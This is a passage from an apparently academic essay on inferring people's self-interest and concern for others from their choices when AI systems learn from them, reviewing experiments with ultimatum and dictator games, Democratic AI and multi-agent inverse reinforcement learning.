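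Their moral judgments did respond to other people's interests. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved. The reluctance to buy may also reflect concern for others, in this case family. In the third survey, respondents who imagined a family member in the car with them rated their likelihood of buying the car that minimises deaths at a median of 19, compared with 50 for the car that protects its passengers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that those who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only their driver. A mother who refuses a car that might sacrifice her child isn't being selfish, but she gives her child far more weight than ten strangers, so a single λ can't describe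 her.

All these answers were hypothetical. Respondents earned 25 cents and nobody had to buy a car. That alone can't explain why the answers differed, because people who wanted to look good could have called the self-sacrificing car moral and also said they would buy it, without having to pay for it. Their admission that they would rather buy the protective car is less flattering and so perhaps more believable, but it doesn't show how much such a rare accident would matter to a real buyer comparing prices.

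### Fair rules from self-interested votes

People can also vote for a fair rule for selfish reasons. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for in a four-player investment game. In each round, players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule determines how to pay it out.

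If the rule is equal shares, the players face much the same problem as the two students. Suppose each of the four players starts with 10 coins. If they all invest everything, each ends with 16. A player who keeps her coins while the others invest theirs ends with 22, her own 10 plus an equal share of 12. If everyone reasons this way, nobody invests and each ends with 10. A selfish player therefore has a reason to vote for a rule that penalises people who don't invest, herself included.

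The choice of rule matters more when players start with different amounts. Suppose one player has 10 coins and invests 5, while three others have 4 each and invest all 4. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The three standard rules that Koster and colleagues compared divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins invested | 8.0 | 6.4 |
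| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins invested | 3.9 | 7.8 |

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. A second system then tried out rules on these simulated players and used reinforcement learning to find which won the most votes. Its rule resembled the last one in the table, but paid almost nothing to players who invested less than about half their coins.

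The researchers tested the AI's rule on 2,508 people in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds under that rule and ten under one of the standard rules, then voted on which to use for a final set of rounds that also earned money. Each vote raised the chance of getting the preferred rule by 25 percentage points, so no one had a reason to vote strategically. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins invested and 54.5% against payment by fraction invested. It had no reliable advantage over payment by fraction invested when inequality was greatest.

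The simulated players voted by the logistic rule with β = 1.4 and λ = 0, so only their own payouts counted and the AI did not learn people's sense of fairness from these votes. Koster and colleagues measured each payout relative to the coins the player started with, because relative payout had predicted votes best in their pilot experiments. When they later analysed the real votes, adding other players' payouts or the level of inequality made the fit worse. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of someone's vote was which rule she expected to make her better off. Which rule she thought was fairer also predicted her vote, but much less strongly. Koster and colleagues conclude that people voted "mostly, but not exclusively" out of self-interest.

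The rule favoured the poorer players largely because they had three of the four votes. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training might well have produced a rule that favoured the rich. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the system's objective.

Self-interest also limited how much the majority could take, because a selfish person with few coins has reason to let the rich player earn something. The researchers trained another version with simulated players who tried only to maximise their earnings. Its rule paid mainly the poorer players whenever the players started with different amounts. Real players with more coins soon stopped investing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. Overall, 57% of voters preferred the original rule.

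Players in this game knew whether they were rich when they voted. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) withheld that kind of knowledge from some participants, following the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose principles more fairly if they don't know which position they will occupy. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people online for a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of different quality. Participants expected their bonus to depend on their harvest. Each chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some knew which field they had when they chose.

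In four of the five studies, participants who didn't know their position chose the principle of helping the worst-off more often than those who did. In the two largest studies, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of the participants who knew their position chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those who didn't know chose it.

A selfish person could make the same choice out of caution. Suppose the fields yield 2, 6, 10 and 14 trees, and the assistant can add either 4 trees to the worst field or 8 to the best. Someone who doesn't know which field is hers and wants the highest expected harvest will choose to help the best field, which adds an average of 2 trees instead of 1. But suppose her utility is the square root of her harvest, so that each further tree matters less to her. Helping the worst field would then raise her utility by 1.04 if that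 field is hers, while helping the best would raise it by 0.95 if that one is hers. She therefore chooses to help the worst-off because she might be one of them.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more than risk. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in the choices they made without knowing their position, while whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. The second figure is probably too high as a measure of fairness's influence, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" will easily call that fair.

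The fifth study gives better evidence against pure caution. Its options were labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and participants saw only what each position would harvest. A cautious selfish person needs no other information, but not knowing one's position no longer had a significant effect. The fourth study points the other way. Participants were told that the other players were bots, and those who didn't know their position still chose to help the worst-off more often. They can't have been acting out of concern for the other players, but they may have been cautious or have liked choosing what sounded right. Each study had only about 250 participants, so neither result is very precise.

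After the harvest, the researchers assigned participants to a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some had benefited from the principle of helping the worst-off but would now do better under the other one. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept the principle of helping the worst-off, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Weidinger and colleagues see this as a sign that people endorse such choices on reflection. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

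### Which answer a learner should use

Which figure an AI system should use depends on what it is deciding. If an assistant is deciding whether to deactivate one student's TikTok account while her classmates keep theirs, it should use the $59 that the average user wants for leaving alone. If a university or a regulator asks a system whether everyone should leave, it should use the $28 that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. Developers risk confusing these two decisions when they train a system on people's individual choices and then use it to set a policy for all of them. In the example of the two students, a system that followed each student's own choices would leave both at −30, while one that could propose that they leave together would bring both to 0, even though neither cares about the other.

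A learner could avoid the confusion by estimating how much a person values each combination of her own actions and other people's, as Bursztyn and colleagues do in their model. Watching her use the app while everyone else does shows at most that using it is $60 better for her than leaving alone. Compared with a ban, using it and leaving alone could be worth −$30 and −$90 to her, or $60 and $0. A ban would make her $30 better off with the first pair of values and $60 worse off with the second. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which pair is right, because the learner needs information about a world in which other people behave differently.

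People choosing a rule for everyone have usually never lived under it. Few students have spent a month at a university where no one uses TikTok, so they are partly guessing when they say what that would be worth to them. Koster and colleagues' players had tried both rules for ten rounds before they voted, so their votes were better informed. A school could similarly try a month without phones before asking its students whether to make the change permanent.

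If the learner also needs to know whether a student cares about her classmates, it could ask whether she would rather have a ban that applied to everyone but her. She should believe that her answer will decide what happens, since a selfish student who knew the question was hypothetical could easily say no.

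## How people behave when they know they are training an AI

Someone who knows that an AI system will learn from her choice may also consider how it will affect the system's behavior. If she turns down a bad offer, she loses the money, but the system may make a better offer to the next person. An observer who doesn't know she is training the system can misread her refusal. A person who supplies one in a hundred of the training choices has less influence on the system than someone who supplies them all, and she may also feel less responsible for what it does.

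### Refusing money to make an AI fairer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept any offer above zero, but in experiments people often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total.

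Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used this game in five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI proposer and did not mention training to the others. People who knew about the training rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from a fairer AI.

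In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same team (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), each participant accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. Each participant's bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. In the first experiment, 110 people knew that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation as estimated from the test statistics. The two groups responded alike to offers of $4 or more.

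These participants could have been trying to get better offers for themselves, so the second experiment added a group of 107 people who knew that only others would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about 0.7 standard deviations more often than people who heard nothing about training, compared with about 0.6 for those who would face the AI themselves. The difference between the two training groups was not statistically significant, so the hope of personal gain doesn't seem to explain the effect. Treiman and colleagues note that people may still have expected something in return, if they assumed that other participants were training a fair AI for them.

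Fairness also cost participants very little. Rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was the one that counted, so the average cost was about 0.6 cents. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam next to every offer, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, while the comparison group did not. Some of the effect could come from feeling watched.

### What a rejection shows

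Rejecting an offer costs both the responder and the proposer money, so it isn't altruistic towards the proposer. Suppose the responder is offered $2 out of $10. With an altruism weight of λ, accepting is worth 2 + 8λ to her and rejecting is worth nothing, so she rejects only if λ is below −0.25, which makes her hostile. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequality aversion gives a more charitable explanation. Under it, accepting is worth 2 − 6 × envy, so she rejects if her envy is above 1/3.

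She may also want to punish the proposer for being unfair. If that were the main motive, people should have been more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI, which has no use for the money. But participants in the 2023 experiments treated offers from AI and from people alike, although most earlier studies had found more tolerance towards machines. Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have felt angry at the human proposers, whom they saw only as silhouettes.

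When an AI learns from the responses, even a responder who wishes the proposer well can have a reason to reject. Suppose a responder has λ = 0.2 towards everyone, so that accepting the $2 is worth 3.6 to her. She expects that if she rejects it, the AI will offer ten later participants $2 more each. Their gain of $20 is worth 4 to her, so she rejects. A learner whose model left out the training would infer a λ below −0.25. In this example only responders with λ above 1/6 reject, so the learner would infer that the most generous responders are the most hostile.

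### Intuition, calculation and habit

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants still responded to offers, but their responses trained an AI responder, which would later receive proposals from them or from other participants. This gave people who would make their own proposals a financial reason to accept every offer. If such a participant accepts $1, she earns $1 now and trains the AI to accept $1 later, when she can keep $9. If she rejects it, she earns nothing now and may later face an AI that rejects anything below $4.

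In three experiments, participants who were training an AI rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The rejections are good evidence that participants weren't working out how to earn the most, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone could think carefully about fairness and decide that an AI should refuse bad offers.

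The change in behaviour also outlasted the training. In the 2024 studies, the researchers invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues describe the behaviour as a habit. People may instead have settled on what they considered an acceptable offer and kept to it, in which case their preferences had changed.

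Which explanation is right affects which choices a learner should give more weight. Beshears and colleagues gave more weight to credit card holders' later choices because the cardholders had learned from experience to avoid fees. If experience of training an AI helps people work out what they think is fair, their later choices deserve more weight for the same reason. If it only leaves them with a habit, their earlier choices are better evidence. In either case, a developer can't get people's original behaviour back by telling them the training is over.

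The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". But the comparison group presumably had the same tendency, so the mention of training must at least have strengthened it.

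### Giving that trains an algorithm

Giving money away is a more direct sign of concern for another player than rejecting an offer. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) describes two experiments that used dictator games to train an algorithm. Both members of a pair first did tedious tasks to earn money. One of them, the dictator, then chose 30 times between two ways of dividing it. The researchers paid out one of these choices, drawn at random. In a 31st round, an algorithm predicted which of two new options the dictator would have chosen, and the researchers paid out that prediction too. All the dictators knew this before they started.

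One of the two experiments, published in 2022, tested whether dictators would be more generous if the algorithm also affected people who took part later. Telling them that their choices would train the algorithm for a future pair made no difference. Paying them half of what the future dictator received made no difference either, which isn't surprising, since selfish choices then earned them money twice. Dictators became less selfish only when the algorithm's later decisions could harm them personally.

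This seems to conflict with the ultimatum experiments, in which people gave up money to train an AI that only others would face, but the comparison groups were different. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not. Klockmann and colleagues' dictators were all already training an algorithm for their own pair, and the new information concerned only an additional pair. Generosity also cost more in the dictator games, where the amounts were worth several euros rather than a few cents.

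### One contributor among a hundred

The other experiment varied how much each dictator's choices counted in the algorithm's training data. Its 127 dictators, mostly students in Frankfurt, took part online in the summer of 2020.

| Who trained the algorithm | Dictators | Her share of the data behind her own pair's payoffs in round 31 | Her effect on another pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| She alone, for her own pair | 34 | 100% | None |
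| She and one earlier dictator | 34 | 50% | The earlier pair got an extra payment, half the size of her own pair's |
| She and 99 earlier dictators | 29 | 1% | None |
| She alone, for another pair | 30 | 0% | Her choices were all of the data behind that pair's payoffs |

Only the 31st round differed. In the first 30 rounds, a dictator who took the generous option always gave up the full difference if that round was the one that counted. Having 99 other contributors reduced her influence on the algorithm but didn't reduce the amount she gave up by being generous.

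To estimate how much dictators cared about the other player, Klockmann and colleagues fitted the function

U = (1 − w) × r_self + w × r_other

where w takes one value when the dictator gets less than the receiver and another when she gets more. The altruism weight is λ = w/(1 − w). The next table gives both, along with how often dictators took the selfish option when the other option would have paid the receiver more and them less.

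| Who trained the algorithm | Selfish choices | w when behind | w when ahead | λ when behind | λ when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She alone, for her own pair | 66% | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| She and one earlier dictator | 80% | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| She and 99 earlier dictators | 80% | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| She alone, for another pair | 69% | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

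A typical dictator who was ahead would give up as much as 65 cents to get the receiver another euro if she alone trained the algorithm for her own pair, but only 34 cents if she was one of a hundred. The increase in selfish choices from 66% to 80% is statistically significant for both kinds of shared training. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because each group had about 30 dictators and the differences over all 30 choices were significant only at the 10% level after adjustment for age, gender, field and length of study. The version that Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) published in the *European Economic Review* also concludes that spreading responsibility over many contributors leads to algorithms that favour selfish decisions.

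### Why the dictators gave less

The formula for a moral vote can be adapted to this experiment. Let c be what the generous option costs the dictator, B what it gives the receiver, e her expressive payoff from choosing it, and s her share of the data that determines her own pair's payoffs in round 31. She chooses the generous option when

(1 + s)(λB − c) + e > 0

The 1 stands for the choice's direct payoff, which is the same no matter who else trains the algorithm, and the s stands for the choice's effect through the algorithm.

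If e is zero, s doesn't affect the sign of the generous option's value, so a pure altruist should choose the same way whether she trains the algorithm alone or with 99 others. If e is positive and constant, sharing the training should make people more generous. Suppose the generous option leaves a dictator worse off by 0.5 even after she counts the receiver's gain (λB − c = −0.5), and e is 0.8. If she trains the algorithm alone, the generous option is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 to her, so she rejects it. If she is one of a hundred, it is worth about −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so she chooses it. The real dictators became less generous when they shared the training.

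The share of selfish choices rose from 66% to 80%, which carelessness can't explain either. Under the logistic rule, people choose more randomly when less depends on the choice, so carelessness would have brought the share closer to 50%.

Before the experiment, Klockmann and colleagues thought that dictators with little influence on their own payoff in round 31 might take more money in the earlier rounds to make up for it. To test this, they included dictators who trained the algorithm for another pair. These dictators had no influence on their own payoff in round 31, yet they were about as generous as those who trained it for their own pair. The researchers conclude that dictators responded to how responsible they were for the algorithm's decision, not to the money.

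Ordinary concern for others could also explain why dictators who trained the algorithm for another pair gave more than those who were one of a hundred trainers. Their choices affected two more people, and an altruist would take both into account. Suppose λ is 0.4, c is 5 and B is 10. Being generous in her own pair is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to the dictator. In the other pair, the receiver would gain 10 and the dictator would lose 5, which adds 0.4 × 5 = 2, so she chooses the generous option. But concern for others can't explain why dictators who trained the algorithm alone for their own pair also gave more, since for them the algorithm only repeated the original trade-off. Felt responsibility explains both results, but Klockmann and colleagues inferred it from the choices and didn't measure it.

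The researchers asked dictators to guess what an algorithm trained by other people would choose. Those who expected selfish decisions were more selfish themselves, but the relationship was not statistically significant among dictators who were one of a hundred people training the algorithm. The researchers suggest that people with almost no influence don't need other people's selfishness as an excuse. That goes beyond the data, because the estimates are too imprecise to show that the relationship differed between groups. The dictators' guesses may also have reflected their own choices, since selfish people may expect others to be like them.

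### Moral voters and selfish trainers

According to the low-cost theory that Feddersen and colleagues tested, people vote more morally when their vote is less likely to decide the election. The dictators, by contrast, gave less when their choices had less influence on the algorithm. Part of the explanation is that a moral vote has a small expected cost when it is unlikely to decide the election. A dictator who chooses the generous option gives up the same amount of money however many others train the algorithm, like the people who refused the money in Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment.

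This explains why sharing didn't make the dictators more generous, but not why it made them more selfish. Something else must also shrink to explain that, and e is the obvious candidate. A dictator who trains the algorithm alone may feel bad about choosing the selfish option because she is solely responsible for everything that follows from it. She may feel less bad if 99 others also train the algorithm.

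A single person could then show both patterns. Suppose her expressive payoff is 1.5 when she alone decides the outcome and 0.3 when her share of the influence is 1%. In an election, a moral result would leave her worse off by 2 after she counts what others gain. In the dictator game, a generous choice would leave her worse off by 0.5, and by another 0.5 if the algorithm copies it.

| | Entirely up to her | Her influence is 1% |
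|---|---|---|
| Value of a moral vote | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.02 + 0.3 = 0.28 |
| Value of a generous choice that trains the algorithm | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | −0.505 + 0.3 = −0.205 |

As her influence falls, her vote switches from selfish to moral and her choice in the dictator game switches from generous to selfish, though her λ stays the same. The numbers don't need to be chosen very carefully. For people who are close to indifferent when the outcome is entirely up to them, both switches occur if e falls by about 50% to 99%. With a smaller fall, sharing wouldn't make the dictator more selfish, and with a larger one it wouldn't make the voter more moral.

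The evidence suggests that e drops once somebody else shares the decision and then falls slowly, if at all. If e fell in proportion to a person's influence, dictators who shared the training with one other person should have been between those who trained the algorithm alone and those who were one of a hundred in how selfish they were. Instead they were as selfish as those who were one of a hundred, although with so few dictators the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about nine percentage points. Morton and Tyran's Danish voters also paid to vote when their chance of deciding the election was around one in a trillion, which they would hardly have done if e had shrunk to a trillionth of its size.

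If so, people should be most generous when they decide alone, less generous in a small group, and more generous again in a larger group, where a moral vote costs less. The Innsbruck participants who voted on carbon offsets followed this pattern when they could see the consequences, although those in groups may have voted less generously to protect the other members' earnings. Feess and colleagues' evidence of guilt sharing also fits.

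The reconciliation is therefore plausible, but it has not had a demanding test, partly because a wide range of values for e would fit. A better experiment would pay dictators only through the algorithm, so that the money they gave up by being generous shrank along with their influence, as it does in an election. If the reconciliation is right, dictators who are one of a hundred contributors should then be more generous than dictators who are one of two. If they are just as selfish as in the original experiment, e must shrink almost to nothing when many people contribute, and moral voting would need another explanation.

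### One person, several estimates

Each of the Frankfurt students took part under only one condition, but the groups did not differ significantly in background. The gap between a λ of 0.65 and one of 0.34 therefore probably comes from the situation rather than the people. A learner that pooled data from both kinds of training would get an average that described neither. If it treated λ as a fixed trait, it would also infer that people become less caring as its dataset grows, even if only their sense of responsibility for the result changes.

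The effect should be strongest where people's own earnings are part of what the system learns from. Klockmann and colleagues mention automated investment advice, which financial companies develop from the knowledge of human advisers. An adviser who recommends a product that pays her a high commission keeps the commission, while her recommendation is only a tiny part of the training data. Paid annotators, by contrast, normally earn the same whichever answer they mark. An annotator who cares even slightly about other people can mark the considerate answer without losing any pay, so there is less reason to expect selfish marks. She may be tempted to save effort instead, since a careless mark by one contributor among thousands will hardly change the system.

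A learner can correct for some of this if developers record the instructions contributors received, what they knew about the training, how much their data counted and what they gave up by choosing each option. Hiding the training from contributors would remove one source of distortion, but it would deceive them about how their data is used.

Even a complete record wouldn't settle which λ the system should act on. Klockmann and colleagues recommend building explicit ethical guidelines into such systems instead of just adding up revealed preferences. If the only choice is between the two estimates, there is a case for the higher one. When the algorithm divides money between two people, they bear the full consequence of its decision, however small each contributor's part in it, so it seems reasonable to ask what people choose when they are fully responsible. But a dictator who knows that everything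 depends on her may give more than she thinks is right, just to avoid feeling guilty.

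## How a term for concern for others changes what is inferred

Klockmann and colleagues could estimate how much the dictators in their experiment cared about the other player because they had set the payoffs themselves. A learner that watches people at home or at work isn't given the payoffs. It has to infer from the same choices how good an option is for a person and how much she cares about others. If its model leaves out her concern for others, it will also get her own interest wrong.

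### A choice of shifts

Suppose a nurse can work the early shift or the late one, and a colleague gets the shift she leaves. Taking the early shift (A) is worth 5 to her and 0 to the colleague. Taking the late shift (B) is worth 3 to her and 6 to the colleague. Over many weeks she picks the late shift 73% of the time. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, U(B) must be 1 higher than U(A), because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 73%.

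A learner that assumes self-interest concludes that the late shift is better for her by 1. Suppose another learner's model includes an altruism weight, and it knows that the late shift costs her 2 and brings the colleague 6. Then

−2 + 6λ = 1

so λ is 0.5, and the late shift is worse for her by 2.

While the colleague is there, both learners predict her choices equally well. Then he moves to another ward, nobody else needs the shift she prefers, and the hospital's scheduling system starts choosing her shifts. If the system models her as self-interested, it gives her the late shift every week, which makes her worse off by 2 each time. It also predicts that she would still choose the late shift 73% of the time if she could, although she would now choose it only 12% of the time.

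Hostility also distorts the estimate. For the resident with λ = −0.5 in the first section, the bus stop down the road was worse by 1 than the one at her door, but her utility for it was lower by 2.5 because she also disliked her neighbours' gain. A learner that assumed self-interest would attribute the whole 2.5 to inconvenience. If the town used this estimate to compensate her, it would overpay her by the 1.5 that came from her neighbours' gain.

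### A vote

A learner that has a term for altruism but none for other motives makes a different mistake. In the earlier voting example, if the moral option wins, the voter loses c = 4 and the others gain B = 10 on average. Her altruism weight λ is 0.2, her expressive payoff e is 0.3, and her vote decides the outcome with probability p = 0.1. A moral vote is worth p(λB − c) + e = 0.1 to her, so she casts one. A learner that ignores e can explain that vote only if λB > c, so it infers that her λ is above 0.4, more than twice the true value.

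If the learner sees her vote many times and fits the logistic rule, it gets a precise estimate equal to the true λ plus e/(pB). The error, e/(pB), grows as her vote matters less.

| p | Value of a moral vote to her | Chance that she votes morally (β = 1) | λ inferred without e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | 15% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 57% | 3.2 |

With p = 0.01, the learner infers that she values the others' average gain more than three times as much as her own, and that the moral option is worth 28 to her. If it later decides on her behalf, it will choose that option. Even counting her concern for the others, this leaves her worse off by 2, or by 1.7 if she still gets the expressive payoff from a decision she didn't make.

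### Why one setting is not enough

The scheduling system would not normally have data showing that the late shift is worth 2 less to the nurse. If it has only her colleague's gain of 6, her choices give it one equation with two unknowns, x + 6λ = 1, where x is the late shift's extra value to her. Many pairs of x and λ satisfy this equation.

| Late shift compared with early, for her | λ | Description |
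|---|---|---|
| 4 better | −0.5 | Likes late shifts and dislikes her colleague |
| 1 better | 0 | Likes late shifts a little and is selfish |
| 2 worse | 0.5 | Dislikes late shifts and cares about her colleague |
| 5 worse | 1 | Hates late shifts and values his interests as much as her own |

Watching the nurse with a different colleague would narrow down the list, while watching her for another year would only make the 73% more precise. Suppose she is sometimes on the rota with a woman who gains only 2 when the nurse takes the late shift, and that on those days the nurse takes it 27% of the time. Then the late shift's extra value to her, plus 2λ, equals −1. Subtracting this equation from the first gives 4λ = 2, so the only values that fit both are a λ of 0.5 and a late shift that is worse for her by 2.

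The same approach works for the voter, with p in place of the colleague. A moral vote is worth −1.7 to her if she decides alone and 0.1 if p is 0.1. The learner can calculate from these two numbers that the moral outcome is worth −2 to her and that e is 0.3. If it knows c and B, it can also infer the correct λ, 0.2.

Both calculations hold everything else about the person fixed. They assume that the nurse cares equally about her two colleagues and that the voter's e does not depend on p. The behavior of the dictators who trained an algorithm suggests that e can fall when other people share a decision. If the voter's e were 1.5 when she decided alone and 0.3 otherwise, the same calculation would give a λ of 0.33 instead of 0.2.

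### Learning everyone's interests at once

The nurse's equations also require the learner to know that her colleagues gain 6 and 2. It could try to infer this from their own choices, but they may care about her in turn. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when a learner can infer everybody's interests and altruism weights together. In their model, agents meet in groups of n and act over many steps. Agent i tries to get as much as possible, over time, of

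R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + [λ_i / (n − 1)] × (sum of r_k(s, a_k) over the other agents k in the group)

where s is the current situation and a_i is the agent's own action. This is the utility function from the first section, applied at every step, since dividing the sum by n − 1 gives the others' average interest. Each r depends on that agent's own action and on the situation, so an agent helps or harms the others by changing the situation that they face next. If all the altruism weights are −1, the rewards in a group always add up to zero and the agents are in pure conflict. If they are all n − 1, everyone pursues the same total.

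For the theory, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the learner knows exactly how every agent behaves in every situation, how actions change the situation, and what β is. They also assume that each agent follows the logistic rule given how the others behave, a condition called quantal response equilibrium.

Observing one group isn't enough to identify the agents' interests, even if the learner already knows how altruistic they are. As Skalse and Abate illustrated in their work on discounting, a large gain now and a matching loss one step later leave behaviour unchanged, so the learner can't detect them. In a second group, the agent's partners behave differently, so the same action leads to other situations and the gain and loss no longer cancel.

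This works only if the two groups differ enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis build a matrix from the probabilities that each action leads to each situation in each group, and it must have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of situations. The learner can then rule out every change to the agent's long-run prospects except adding a constant.

Their main theorem concerns n + 1 agents, each observed in two groups. The learner can identify every λ exactly, and every r up to a constant that doesn't affect choices, if and only if each agent's two groups meet this condition. For three people who work in pairs, observing all three pairs puts each person in two groups.

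The proof starts with a learner that has the wrong λ for one agent and rules out the changes that could hide the error. A change in the agent's long-run prospects can't hide it, because that change would be constant, while the error varies with the situation. A change in the agent's own interests can't either, because it would need one value with one set of partners and another with the other set. Rescaling the partners' interests could hide the error, but the learner would then predict the wrong behaviour for the partners. The argument assumes that the partners' interests vary from one situation to another, because if a colleague is equally happy with everything, nobody can tell how much the nurse cares about him.

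### Two methods and how well they did

Real records are finite and β is unknown, so Villin and Dimitrakakis also built two Bayesian methods. Their direct method proposes a set of interests and altruism weights, calculates the resulting equilibrium, and checks how probable the recorded actions would be under it. It averages over possible values of β.

The other method, called policy-oriented, first estimates what each agent does in each situation, without assuming why. It then favours interests and altruism weights under which this behaviour would be nearly optimal. One version measures the shortfall from optimal behaviour by how much an agent could gain by behaving differently. Another, the stability version, measures how far each agent's behaviour is from the logistic response to what the others do, so it relaxes the assumption of logistic choice without dropping it. It is also faster, taking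 384 seconds on the main test against 6,200 for the direct method.

For that test, the researchers generated random games with 512 situations and five possible actions, and drew each agent's λ from the range −5 to 5. Three of four agents played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Every method got 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split among the four, so using more groups did not add data. The table gives the squared error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

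| Method | Error in λ, several groups | Error in λ, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability version | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, possible-gain version | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Existing method, MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| Existing method, MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

For the best method, splitting the same amount of data among several groups reduced the error by a factor of almost 15, and the error in estimating the agents' own interests by a factor of about 7. The existing methods did badly, but they could use only one group, so part of their disadvantage comes from the data rather than the methods.

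The direct method did well even with one group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what can be inferred from behaviour without prior beliefs. The method used a prior in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are probably close to the middle, and the simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumed. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its results got worse as the data grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis think this is because equilibria become harder to fit to larger datasets.

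If a random guess is a uniform draw between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 means that the estimate of λ is typically off by about 0.6. The learner could easily distinguish a devoted friend from an enemy, but not the nurse, whose λ is 0.5, from a selfish person.

### A kitchen with hostile chefs

The researchers next tested whether a system could use what it had learned to help someone. They simulated a small kitchen adapted from the video game *Overcooked*, where two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef cared about delivering soup, one about cooking it, and one about both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so they might block the cooking pot even though they needed each other.

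The researchers then replaced one of the chefs with an AI partner that used the inferred interests, but with an altruism weight they could set to any level. They compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one given everyone's true interests. The difference, averaged over all altruism levels, was 0.025 when the stability method had data on all three pairs of chefs and 0.330 when it had data on only one pair. It was 0.450 for MAMQL, the existing method they tested here.

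When the researchers made MAMQL's partner more altruistic, the chef it was supposed to help did no better and sometimes did worse. The shift example shows how this can happen. Suppose blocking the pot doesn't change a chef's own payoff but lowers his colleague's by 4. If the chef's λ is −0.25, blocking is worth 1 to him. A learner that mistakes this for his own interest will infer that he likes standing in front of the pot. An AI partner meant to help him will then leave him there, even though he would be better off if the soup got made.

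The stability method avoided this harm without measuring λ very precisely. Read the same way, its error in λ of 0.008 means its estimates were typically off by roughly 0.3, about as wide as the whole range of the chefs' altruism weights. The partner could still help because it used the chefs' interests, which the method had recovered well, and replaced their λ with one the researchers chose.

### What the agents know about one another

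All these agents were computer programs built to follow the model, with a fixed λ that was the same towards everybody. Among people, the Frankfurt dictators gave the other player far more weight when they were ahead than when they were behind. If the nurse cares more about one colleague than about the other, the subtraction used to infer her λ gives a wrong answer.

The agents also knew one another's interests, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Suppose the nurse thinks her colleague gains only 3 when she takes the late shift, but he really gains 6. Her choices then imply −2 + 3λ = 1, so her λ is 1. A learner that uses the correct figure of 6 will infer a λ of 0.5, which underestimates her concern for him because it doesn't account for her mistaken belief.

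Somebody who can't see what others feel may judge by what she would feel in their place. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained simulated agents to predict their own rewards and apply the same predictions to what they saw happen to others. In two of three games, the best of these agents cooperated as well as agents that knew the others' true rewards. In the main tests, however, all the agents had the same tastes. When tastes differ, the method estimates what the observer would get from the other's situation. A nurse who loves early shifts and reasons this way will overestimate how much she helps a colleague who likes them less by leaving him one. To infer her λ, a learner would need to model how much she believes he gains as well as how much he actually gains.

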